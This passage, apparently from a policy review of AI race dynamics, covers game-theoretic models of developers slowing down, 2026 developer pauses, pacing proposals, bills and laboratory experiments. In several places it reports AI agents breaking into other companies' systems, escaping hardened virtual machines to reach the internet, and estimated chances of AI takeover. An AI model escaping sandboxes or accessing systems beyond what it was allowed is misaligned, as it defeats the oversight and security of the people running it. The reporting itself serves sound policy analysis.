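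Under a common rule, no developer falls behind, and all of them get the full safety benefit of the delay. They would want to keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth only 0.25%. Racing developers would slow down only if a month was worth at least 33 times as much.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
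| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, if speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The last row is closest to Amodei's proposal, since he hoped for an extra year or two. In this example, an extra year would prevent many catastrophes but leave the risk close to one in two.

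The common rule cuts research by a factor of about 800 but makes the takeoff period less than four times as long, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. If developers that did almost no research also bought fewer chips, the same rule would cause a longer delay.

Gan attributes over 90% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, but this figure depends on the order of the calculation. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger they caused to others, it would fall to 33%. Either change alone would remove much of the extra risk, and averaging over both orders attributes about 65% of it to the contest.

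### One developer slows down alone

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% and its rivals do not have to follow, the rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve, and most of it comes from the careful developer's own AI being much less dangerous. If the rivals did not slow down at all, the risk would still fall to about 61%.

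With milder restraint, one developer acting alone still achieves a similar fraction of the reduction that all three would achieve together. The risk falls to 68% if one developer limits its research to 10%, and to 52% if all three do.

When one developer slows down, whether its rivals do the same depends on the size of the prize. The rivals become more likely to win. If the prize is very large, they then gain proportionally less from going even faster, so they slow down too. If it is smaller, they may speed up. With three developers, the turning point for small changes is a prize three times as valuable as what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With five, it is 15 times as valuable. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution, but a company thinking of slowing down alone should not count on that.

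Publishing discoveries could slow a race even without a rule about speed. If every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and every advance would make everyone's AI more dangerous. In Gan's model, developers would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers often publish late and leave out important details, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals. Letting evaluators monitor progress is easier to arrange because companies don't have to give away their methods.

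### Where the numbers come from

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It gives a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and three leading companies. It says that enforced limits on risk could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The paper offers these figures "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain. Gan treats the figures as a scenario rather than estimates.

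The AI Futures Project also proposes a rule much like the one in Gan's model. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5% gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, though this assumes only 5% goes to safety.

The AI Futures Project points out that a rule like this causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, but the danger is greatest near the end of the takeoff. In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A rule that became stricter as AI improved could therefore improve safety more with the same total delay.

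Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, based on a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%. Racing developers accept a month of delay only if it is worth at least 1.7%, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The race accounts for only 44% of the extra risk, averaged over both orders of calculation.

Gan assumes in both cases that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to the level that would make them do so. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 2.5 in the 75% case, but by only about 1.1 in the 25% case. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if developers race at the assumed speed, but it is not evidence that the contest is that strong.

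If the risk is below about 12%, discounting and each developer's disregard for the danger to others are enough to explain such fast development in the model, even without a race for the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%, so someone who shares the typical researcher's view has little reason to blame fast development mainly on that race.

### If the takeoff is shorter

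Gan also varies the length of the takeoff while keeping the contest as strong as in the main example. The first column below shows how long the takeoff would last if developers spent half their computing power on research. The other columns show what they would actually do.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Research when racing | Takeoff when racing | Risk when racing | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
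|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

Developers race harder in a shorter takeoff because a month of delay is less valuable to them. At 50% research, the safety knowledge gained in an extra month reduces the cumulative hazard by about 11 percentage points whether the takeoff lasts 9 or 18 months. But the extra exposure to dangerous models adds back 6.4 points in the 9-month takeoff and 2.6 in the 18-month one.

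A faster takeoff therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, because developers would have to slow down by a factor of nine under the common rule, instead of about four. This result depends on how long the takeoff lasts, not when it begins, so a developer in Gan's model that moves its forecast for automated programming from 2030 to 2027 but still expects an 18-month takeoff would behave the same.

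### The White House accord

Gan concludes that the September 2026 accord will not slow the race. This conclusion follows almost directly from the accord's terms, which set no speed limit. Gan's calculation is more useful for showing what the audits might achieve.

If every developer spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, developers would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would still fall from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger improvement than when one developer alone almost stops research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. But the accord doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety.

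Audits could also help rivals see how far ahead each company is, which matters a lot in Fudenberg and Koh's model but is not part of Gan's. The accord does not require companies to publish the results, so this benefit may be small.

### Two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal AGI programme and a faster one with fewer precautions. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either chooses the faster programme, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one speeds up, the other's chance of being first is x, which is below 50%.

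If its rival is careful, a country can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x by speeding up. It does so, whatever it expects its rival to do, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than the gain from speeding up, and Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma if c is larger. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 25%, speeding up gains 15. With c at 5, both countries speed up, and with c at 25, they can cooperate if they trust each other.

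In this model, a country never slows down alone, however great the danger, because it suffers the full harm, c, as soon as its rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid some of the danger by slowing down, so a great enough danger can stop a race even if the firms don't trust each other.

Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens before AGI arrives. In each round there is a chance q that it does, and otherwise the countries earn ordinary income from their AI programmes. Let C be a country's income per round if both are careful, and F its income if it alone speeds up. If each country has to keep the same programme until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

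[q/(1 − q)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

A nearer breakthrough means a higher q, the chance of AGI in each round, which makes AGI count for more and ordinary income for less. Expecting AGI soon therefore makes cooperation harder if countries think the prize outweighs the danger, and easier if they think the opposite. In the example with c at 5, if a careful country earns 2 more per round, the two countries can cooperate only while q is below about 17%. If c is 25 and a country that speeds up earns 2 more per round, countries speed up while AGI is far away and can cooperate only once q rises above about 17%.

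*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a state would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when stopping work on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much greater than 1.

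If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and a small advantage usually decides the race, their formulas give three ranges:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Greater uncertainty about who would win lowers these cutoffs, because cutting corners then helps less. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2. With the original level of uncertainty, the cutoffs are about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe victory.

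An uneven race can prevent a joint pause that would be possible between equals. Suppose C is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states behave the same way. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, since it is still likely to win and has more to lose. But the laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it takes the risk. Laggards also gamble in Stafford and colleagues' earlier model.

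The model is less informative about a real moratorium than its title suggests. One of the two states always wins, even when both pause. "Pausing" is therefore closer to slow, completely safe development, which is easier to accept than giving up superintelligence for an unknown period. The states also choose only once, so they cannot catch each other cheating.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control of AI would cause, and cite public letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. But concern among researchers and voters does not necessarily change how a government weighs that danger against the benefits of winning, as the later renaming of those institutes suggests.

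### How danger and timing affect restraint

| Model | If the breakthrough is more dangerous | If it is nearer or progress is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms may still race, even for AGI they expect to be harmful | The date is a result of the race, not an input |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Pacing becomes possible, and at higher risk racing is no longer stable | Pacing is harder if safety falls further behind |
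| Gan | Depends on how much a delay reduces the danger | A shorter takeoff makes developers race harder |
| Abraham and colleagues | Cooperation becomes possible, but only with trust | Helps or hurts cooperation, depending on whether the danger outweighs the prize |
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause becomes possible, then worthwhile even alone | The model has no dates |

Developers do not always slow down when AI is more dangerous, even if they recognise the danger. In Gan's model, if safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main example, the risk at the original speed rises from 75% to 86%. Developers also learn less during a delay, so they use 95% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk reaches 89%. Warnings that AI is dangerous are therefore more likely to slow a race if they come with evidence that researchers could use the extra time to make it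 safer.

Most of these models also assume that competitors agree about the danger. If they disagree, one firm with a low estimate can lead the others to race even when they would prefer that everyone slow down. In the earlier example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose that one firm estimates the effective hazard at 10% a year and the other at 3%. The first would slow down if its rival did. But the second would race because its estimate is below the 5% cutoff, and the first would then race too because 10% is not high enough for it to slow down alone.

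## What developers did after the calls to slow down, August to December 2026

Most of the 2026 models of AI competition are about the conditions under which rivals would slow down together. The companies had no joint limit on speed between August and December, but OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work and published their reasons.

### Pauses and delays

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers or actions. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

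| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it slowed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Incident: its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, and its release | Expected danger: Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
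| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until further notice | Both of the above |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident: a research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Expected danger, with no incident |

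OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to halting development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the government about the delay. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development because of safety concerns. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted differently because of a rule it wrote before it had such a model.

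The halt was only partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that work on Astra could continue where it met the new security requirements. Many other runs had to wait for safer systems, and OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first. The company also made short stops part of its routine. If its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

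Despite these precautions, OpenAI's agents escaped again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company halted training in response from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training then restarted without internet access, KSL reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that when the company had its strongest models attack the new defences, they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and reach the internet.

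The September halt began eight days after Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that pacing was needed. The escape is a better explanation for the halt than the agreement, because OpenAI had paused for similar reasons in August and restarted after changing its security.

By the start of September, Anthropic had also announced temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step in an interview with Fortune (2026), but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

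Anthropic's later delay in pretraining is the clearest case of a developer holding back because of a danger that had not yet appeared. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

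Anthropic's policy did not clearly require this delay. In it, the company promises to wait mainly when it is well ahead or when its competitors are equally careful, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, he announced the delay after it had begun, so his statement is the only evidence outsiders have that pretraining would otherwise have started in November.

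Neither company gave a rival's promise as its reason for any of these pauses. Their public support for pacing may have made the pauses easier to announce, but the record fits each company holding back on its own better than it fits cooperation.

### Releases and capability scores

Developers kept releasing new models after September. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 in June, released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed by 18 November, so all three companies released major models within ten days. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Those seven weeks began around the end of September, when Google signed the White House accord.

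Scores are more informative than a count of releases, in which a cheaper version of an existing model counts as much as a large advance. Epoch AI reported in November that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its Capabilities Index, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

OpenAI had not yet released Astra on 18 August, so the record apparently rose by five points in less than 12 weeks, compared with about three at the earlier rate. Records rise in jumps, and comparing only two models can exaggerate the pace, but these scores show no sign of a slowdown.

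The November 2026 releases also can't show that research continued at full speed, because companies release models months after training them. In January 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which Willison calculated as roughly January to April 2024. Anthropic released the first version in June 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. If similar delays still apply, developers did much of the work on the November 2026 models before Amodei's first essay in September.

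A model that enters pretraining in January 2027 may not reach customers until the middle of that year or later. Changes to reinforcement learning can affect released models sooner, because that stage comes closer to release. OpenAI's August pause could therefore have delayed its autumn models, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the original schedule.

The pauses were also too short for the index to detect. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September halt lasted about 25 days in total. For a company improving by 14 points a year, a complete stop of that length would have reduced its gain by only about one point, and a six-week stop by 1.6 points. Differences that small could easily come from the choice of tests or the timing of a release.

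### Amodei's second essay

Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. In the same essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
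2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer would admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement.
5. The government would pace the frontier, with the power to block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. A complete ban on such help would be impractical because AI already does some of the work of building better AI, such as writing code that filters training data.

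Such a rule would delay progress by less than the length of the wait, because older models could continue the research. Suppose that a new model does research k times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, the old model does work that would have taken the new model w/k days. The delay is therefore

w(1 − 1/k) days.

The rule delays research most when a new model would speed it up the most. A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double its speed, but by only 10 days if the model would make it 20% faster. For a 90-day wait, the delays are 45 and 15 days.

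Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each version would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

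These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none of them was significant.

According to the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a lead over a rival that is a few months behind, so Anthropic could lose its position. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's, so the delay may hardly change when somebody builds a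 dangerous system.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days, and only half that if each model does research twice as fast as the one before.

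Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei apparently thinks that good safety work and a domestic slowdown could achieve much of that reduction in risk. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to align superintelligence, so a delay that Amodei would consider useful would seem tiny to Lifland.

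Amodei also defends his "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for a company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy also works from second place, as Amodei accepts, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed. Anthropic could test this by delaying long enough to lose the lead.

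### How to measure speed

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a shared way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to compare their models' log-perplexity, also called the loss in the 2020 scaling laws. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures he released. The last column gives the typical probability of the correct next piece of text, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

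| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI says that its models' losses fell at a steeply accelerating rate in 2026, and that many pretraining advances could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. The reported losses are further evidence that progress sped up, and they reflect work that can't be seen from release dates.

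Loss has an important advantage over computing power as a measure because it also reflects improvements in methods. If the 2020 scaling law applied here, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about seven times as much computing power. A company with better methods could achieve the same fall with much less, and a rule that counted only chips would miss it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point about efficiency.

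Pachocki's measure has a limitation of its own, because it covers only pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, without any new pretraining. Under a limit on loss alone, developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. The measure would not detect a pause like OpenAI's in August either. Companies would also need to test their models on the same text and make sure that nobody had trained on it.

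Pachocki acknowledged that competitors could learn more about OpenAI's position from the figures, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted parts of the METR assessment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps rivals sustain a slowdown, and Pachocki's decision provides some of that openness. A single voluntary release is only a start, though, since OpenAI could stop publishing as soon as the numbers became commercially awkward.

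Anthropic has also begun to publish data on its speed. By 8 December, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about which unit to measure speed in and when to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026).

Amodei's and Altman's proposals of 30 November also differ. Altman responded to Amodei's essay within hours (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He asked for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, but developers would need safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

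Anthropic's waiting period would apply to the next big improvement, whatever its level. OpenAI's limit would apply only at particular levels, so a company could move as fast as it liked between them. OpenAI's limit would also require a way to compare an AI's intelligence with a person's, which loss does not provide. A government could adopt both, but if it adopted only OpenAI's, it would have little reason to restrict AI research until models were close to the limit.

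### Evaluators and the bills before Congress

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as he promised in September. METR's October assessment showed that outsiders with inside access can learn things about a company's speed that its product releases would not reveal. In August, OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organisations in its new approach to safety.

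Amodei wants any federal law to let states pass stricter ones in most areas, and says obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. These positions are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants weak federal rules to protect itself.

Members of Congress were already pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Transformer, an AI newsletter, compares three larger proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December.

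| Proposal | Most relevant difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would do little to slow automated research, because a company can use an unreleased model on its own projects. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. On the timeline of Lifland and his co-authors, top-expert-dominating AI could well arrive before then, in which case the limit would come too late. Someone who expects such AI in the 2030s would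 see 18 months as a reasonable time to set up an agency.

Amodei wants any such agency to follow a clear administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have the government make them than have companies judge their own products.

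### Investors and Chinese competitors

Slowing down could lower a company's share price, but Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed. Its shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei's second essay. On the morning he published it, they rose about 8% to $98.85 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay did not affect any model Anthropic was already selling. Investors might react differently to a delay that left the company without a competitive product.

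A stock listing can also give a company commercial reasons to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that cynics suspected developers of trying to shut out competitors or control their spending before going public, and also considered a chip shortage as a possible reason. Neither cost nor a shortage explains OpenAI's August pause very well, since its new monitoring required extra computing power and a company usually has to pay for its chips even when they sit idle.

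Siegler also writes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, a change that had little to do with safety. Both companies own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and can sell those companies' models alongside cheaper ones. Microsoft and Amazon may have pulled back because developing frontier models had become expensive, much as Inflection and Adept did in 2024.

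Chinese competition limits how long American companies are willing to wait. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

When Chinese developers publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, customers can run the model themselves, so an American company that stops improving may soon have to compete with a nearly free model. A waiting period would also be hard to enforce once anyone could download a model and use it for research. American law could still restrict the few companies with the largest data centres, but it could not make a Chinese developer wait 60 days before using its own model to build the next one.

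## What experiments, surveys and market prices show

Researchers can put volunteers in an artificial race and change the conditions. This is a small-scale substitute for rerunning real events, since nobody can repeat the autumn of 2026 with different forecasts to see whether Anthropic would still have delayed its next model. Researchers can also test how people respond to talk of a race, or check how investors react when a new model comes out.

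### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han based their experiment on the idealised race model by Han and colleagues. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player took either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

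An unsafe step also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe steps multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race could not suffer a setback.

The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length. In the fourth column, both players are safe for eight rounds, and then one takes an unsafe step while the other stays safe.

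| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe step at the end | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, two reckless players lose almost everything. But a single unsafe step that breaks a tie is nearly as attractive as when the maximum risk is 10%, because it wins the whole prize and adds only one ninth of the maximum risk. This may be why players paid so little attention to the level of risk.

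The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later. Its players were more reckless, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the 10% group and the others. Players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

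The rival's last move was a better predictor. Suppose a player has just made a safe step, is about level with the rival, and has a 50% chance of choosing an unsafe step next if the rival's last step was also safe. If the rival's last step was unsafe, that chance would be about 65%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, this effect was about half as large and just missed statistical significance.

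The effect of position was weaker still. If both players' last choices had been safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%, and being one step ahead lowered it to about 43%. This effect was barely significant and reversed slightly if the player's own last choice had been unsafe and the rival's safe. The claim in the study's title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore too strong.

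The rules of the game also explain part of any such effect. A player who is sure to lose should always choose the unsafe step, because it earns 1.4 extra points and carries no risk, but a player who is sure to win has a reason to be careful. At a maximum risk of 60%, each unsafe step loses that player about 7 points on average. Real developers that are behind still face risks from unsafe steps. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, even though OpenAI had not won the race.

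The stakes were also tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The experiment is some evidence that people become reckless when others are, even when this endangers them, but much weaker evidence about how executives would treat a danger to everyone.

### Patent races with real players

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers played the patent race from Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. The model predicts that leaders will invest more than followers, but leaders in the experiment did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind. The model also predicts that a wider gap will bring the race close to a monopoly, and this did not happen either.

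Tied players did invest more as they approached the end. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a nearer prize makes competitors speed up. But Zizzo warned that players generally invested more the further they had progressed, for reasons the theory does not explain, so the nearer prize may not have been the cause.

A later experiment fits the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players could benefit from their rivals' knowledge. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players also invested more in response to knowledge that had spilled over to them in the previous round.

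Followers made the least effort in that patent race experiment but were somewhat more reckless in the AI race, perhaps because the costs differed. Effort in the patent race cost money, so a player who was far behind could save by giving up. Unsafe steps in the AI race earned extra, so a player who was behind saved nothing by being careful. A real developer that falls behind could both spend less on chips and shorten its tests, so an experiment that offers only one of these choices would miss part of its response.

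### Role-playing exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. They decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to make agreements, and facilitators judge the results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025), draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the imagined world, and that players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain.

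Such games allow for choices that laboratory experiments leave out, such as spying, alliances and bluffing, and can show planners a problem they had not considered. But they are poor tests of cause and effect, because the designers decide in advance how dangerous AI is and how quickly it can improve, and players may act as they think a president or chief executive would in a story. Facilitators' memories of what usually happened are not measurements, either. A better test would be to run the same game many times with randomly chosen teams, telling half of them to expect the breakthrough soon and half much later.

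### Talk of a race and public opinion

If calling AI development a race makes voters want more speed, leaders who do so may help to create the race they describe. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey report published in January 2019, came close to testing this. The survey had 2,000 American respondents, according to its *Appendix C*. Some of them read one of three short news articles:

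1. The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
2. An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
3. An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The first article, which made the usual argument for racing, had little effect on either answer. The second lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, and nothing else changed much. That one result may be due to chance, because three articles and two questions allowed six comparisons, and the third article contained nearly the same warning but had little effect.

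A more basic problem with the design is that every respondent, including those who read no article, had just been told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore can't show what respondents would have thought if nobody had mentioned a race.

Researchers found a clearer effect in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised online experiment in which some internet users received reminders of competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. Data helps companies build AI, so this is indirect evidence that rivalry can make the public willing to give something up for the sake of domestic developers. The experiment did not test attitudes to safety rules or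 the speed of development.

Recent polls suggest that Americans can want both to lead in AI and to regulate it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. But according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. In a survey of 2,299 registered voters a year earlier, a majority supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

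*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, asking people in seven countries to compare invented sets of rules whose features varied, which shows how much each feature matters to them. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. None of these surveys randomly chose which people would see AI described as a race, so they can't show whether that description changes what the public wants.

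### What experts think of competitive pressure

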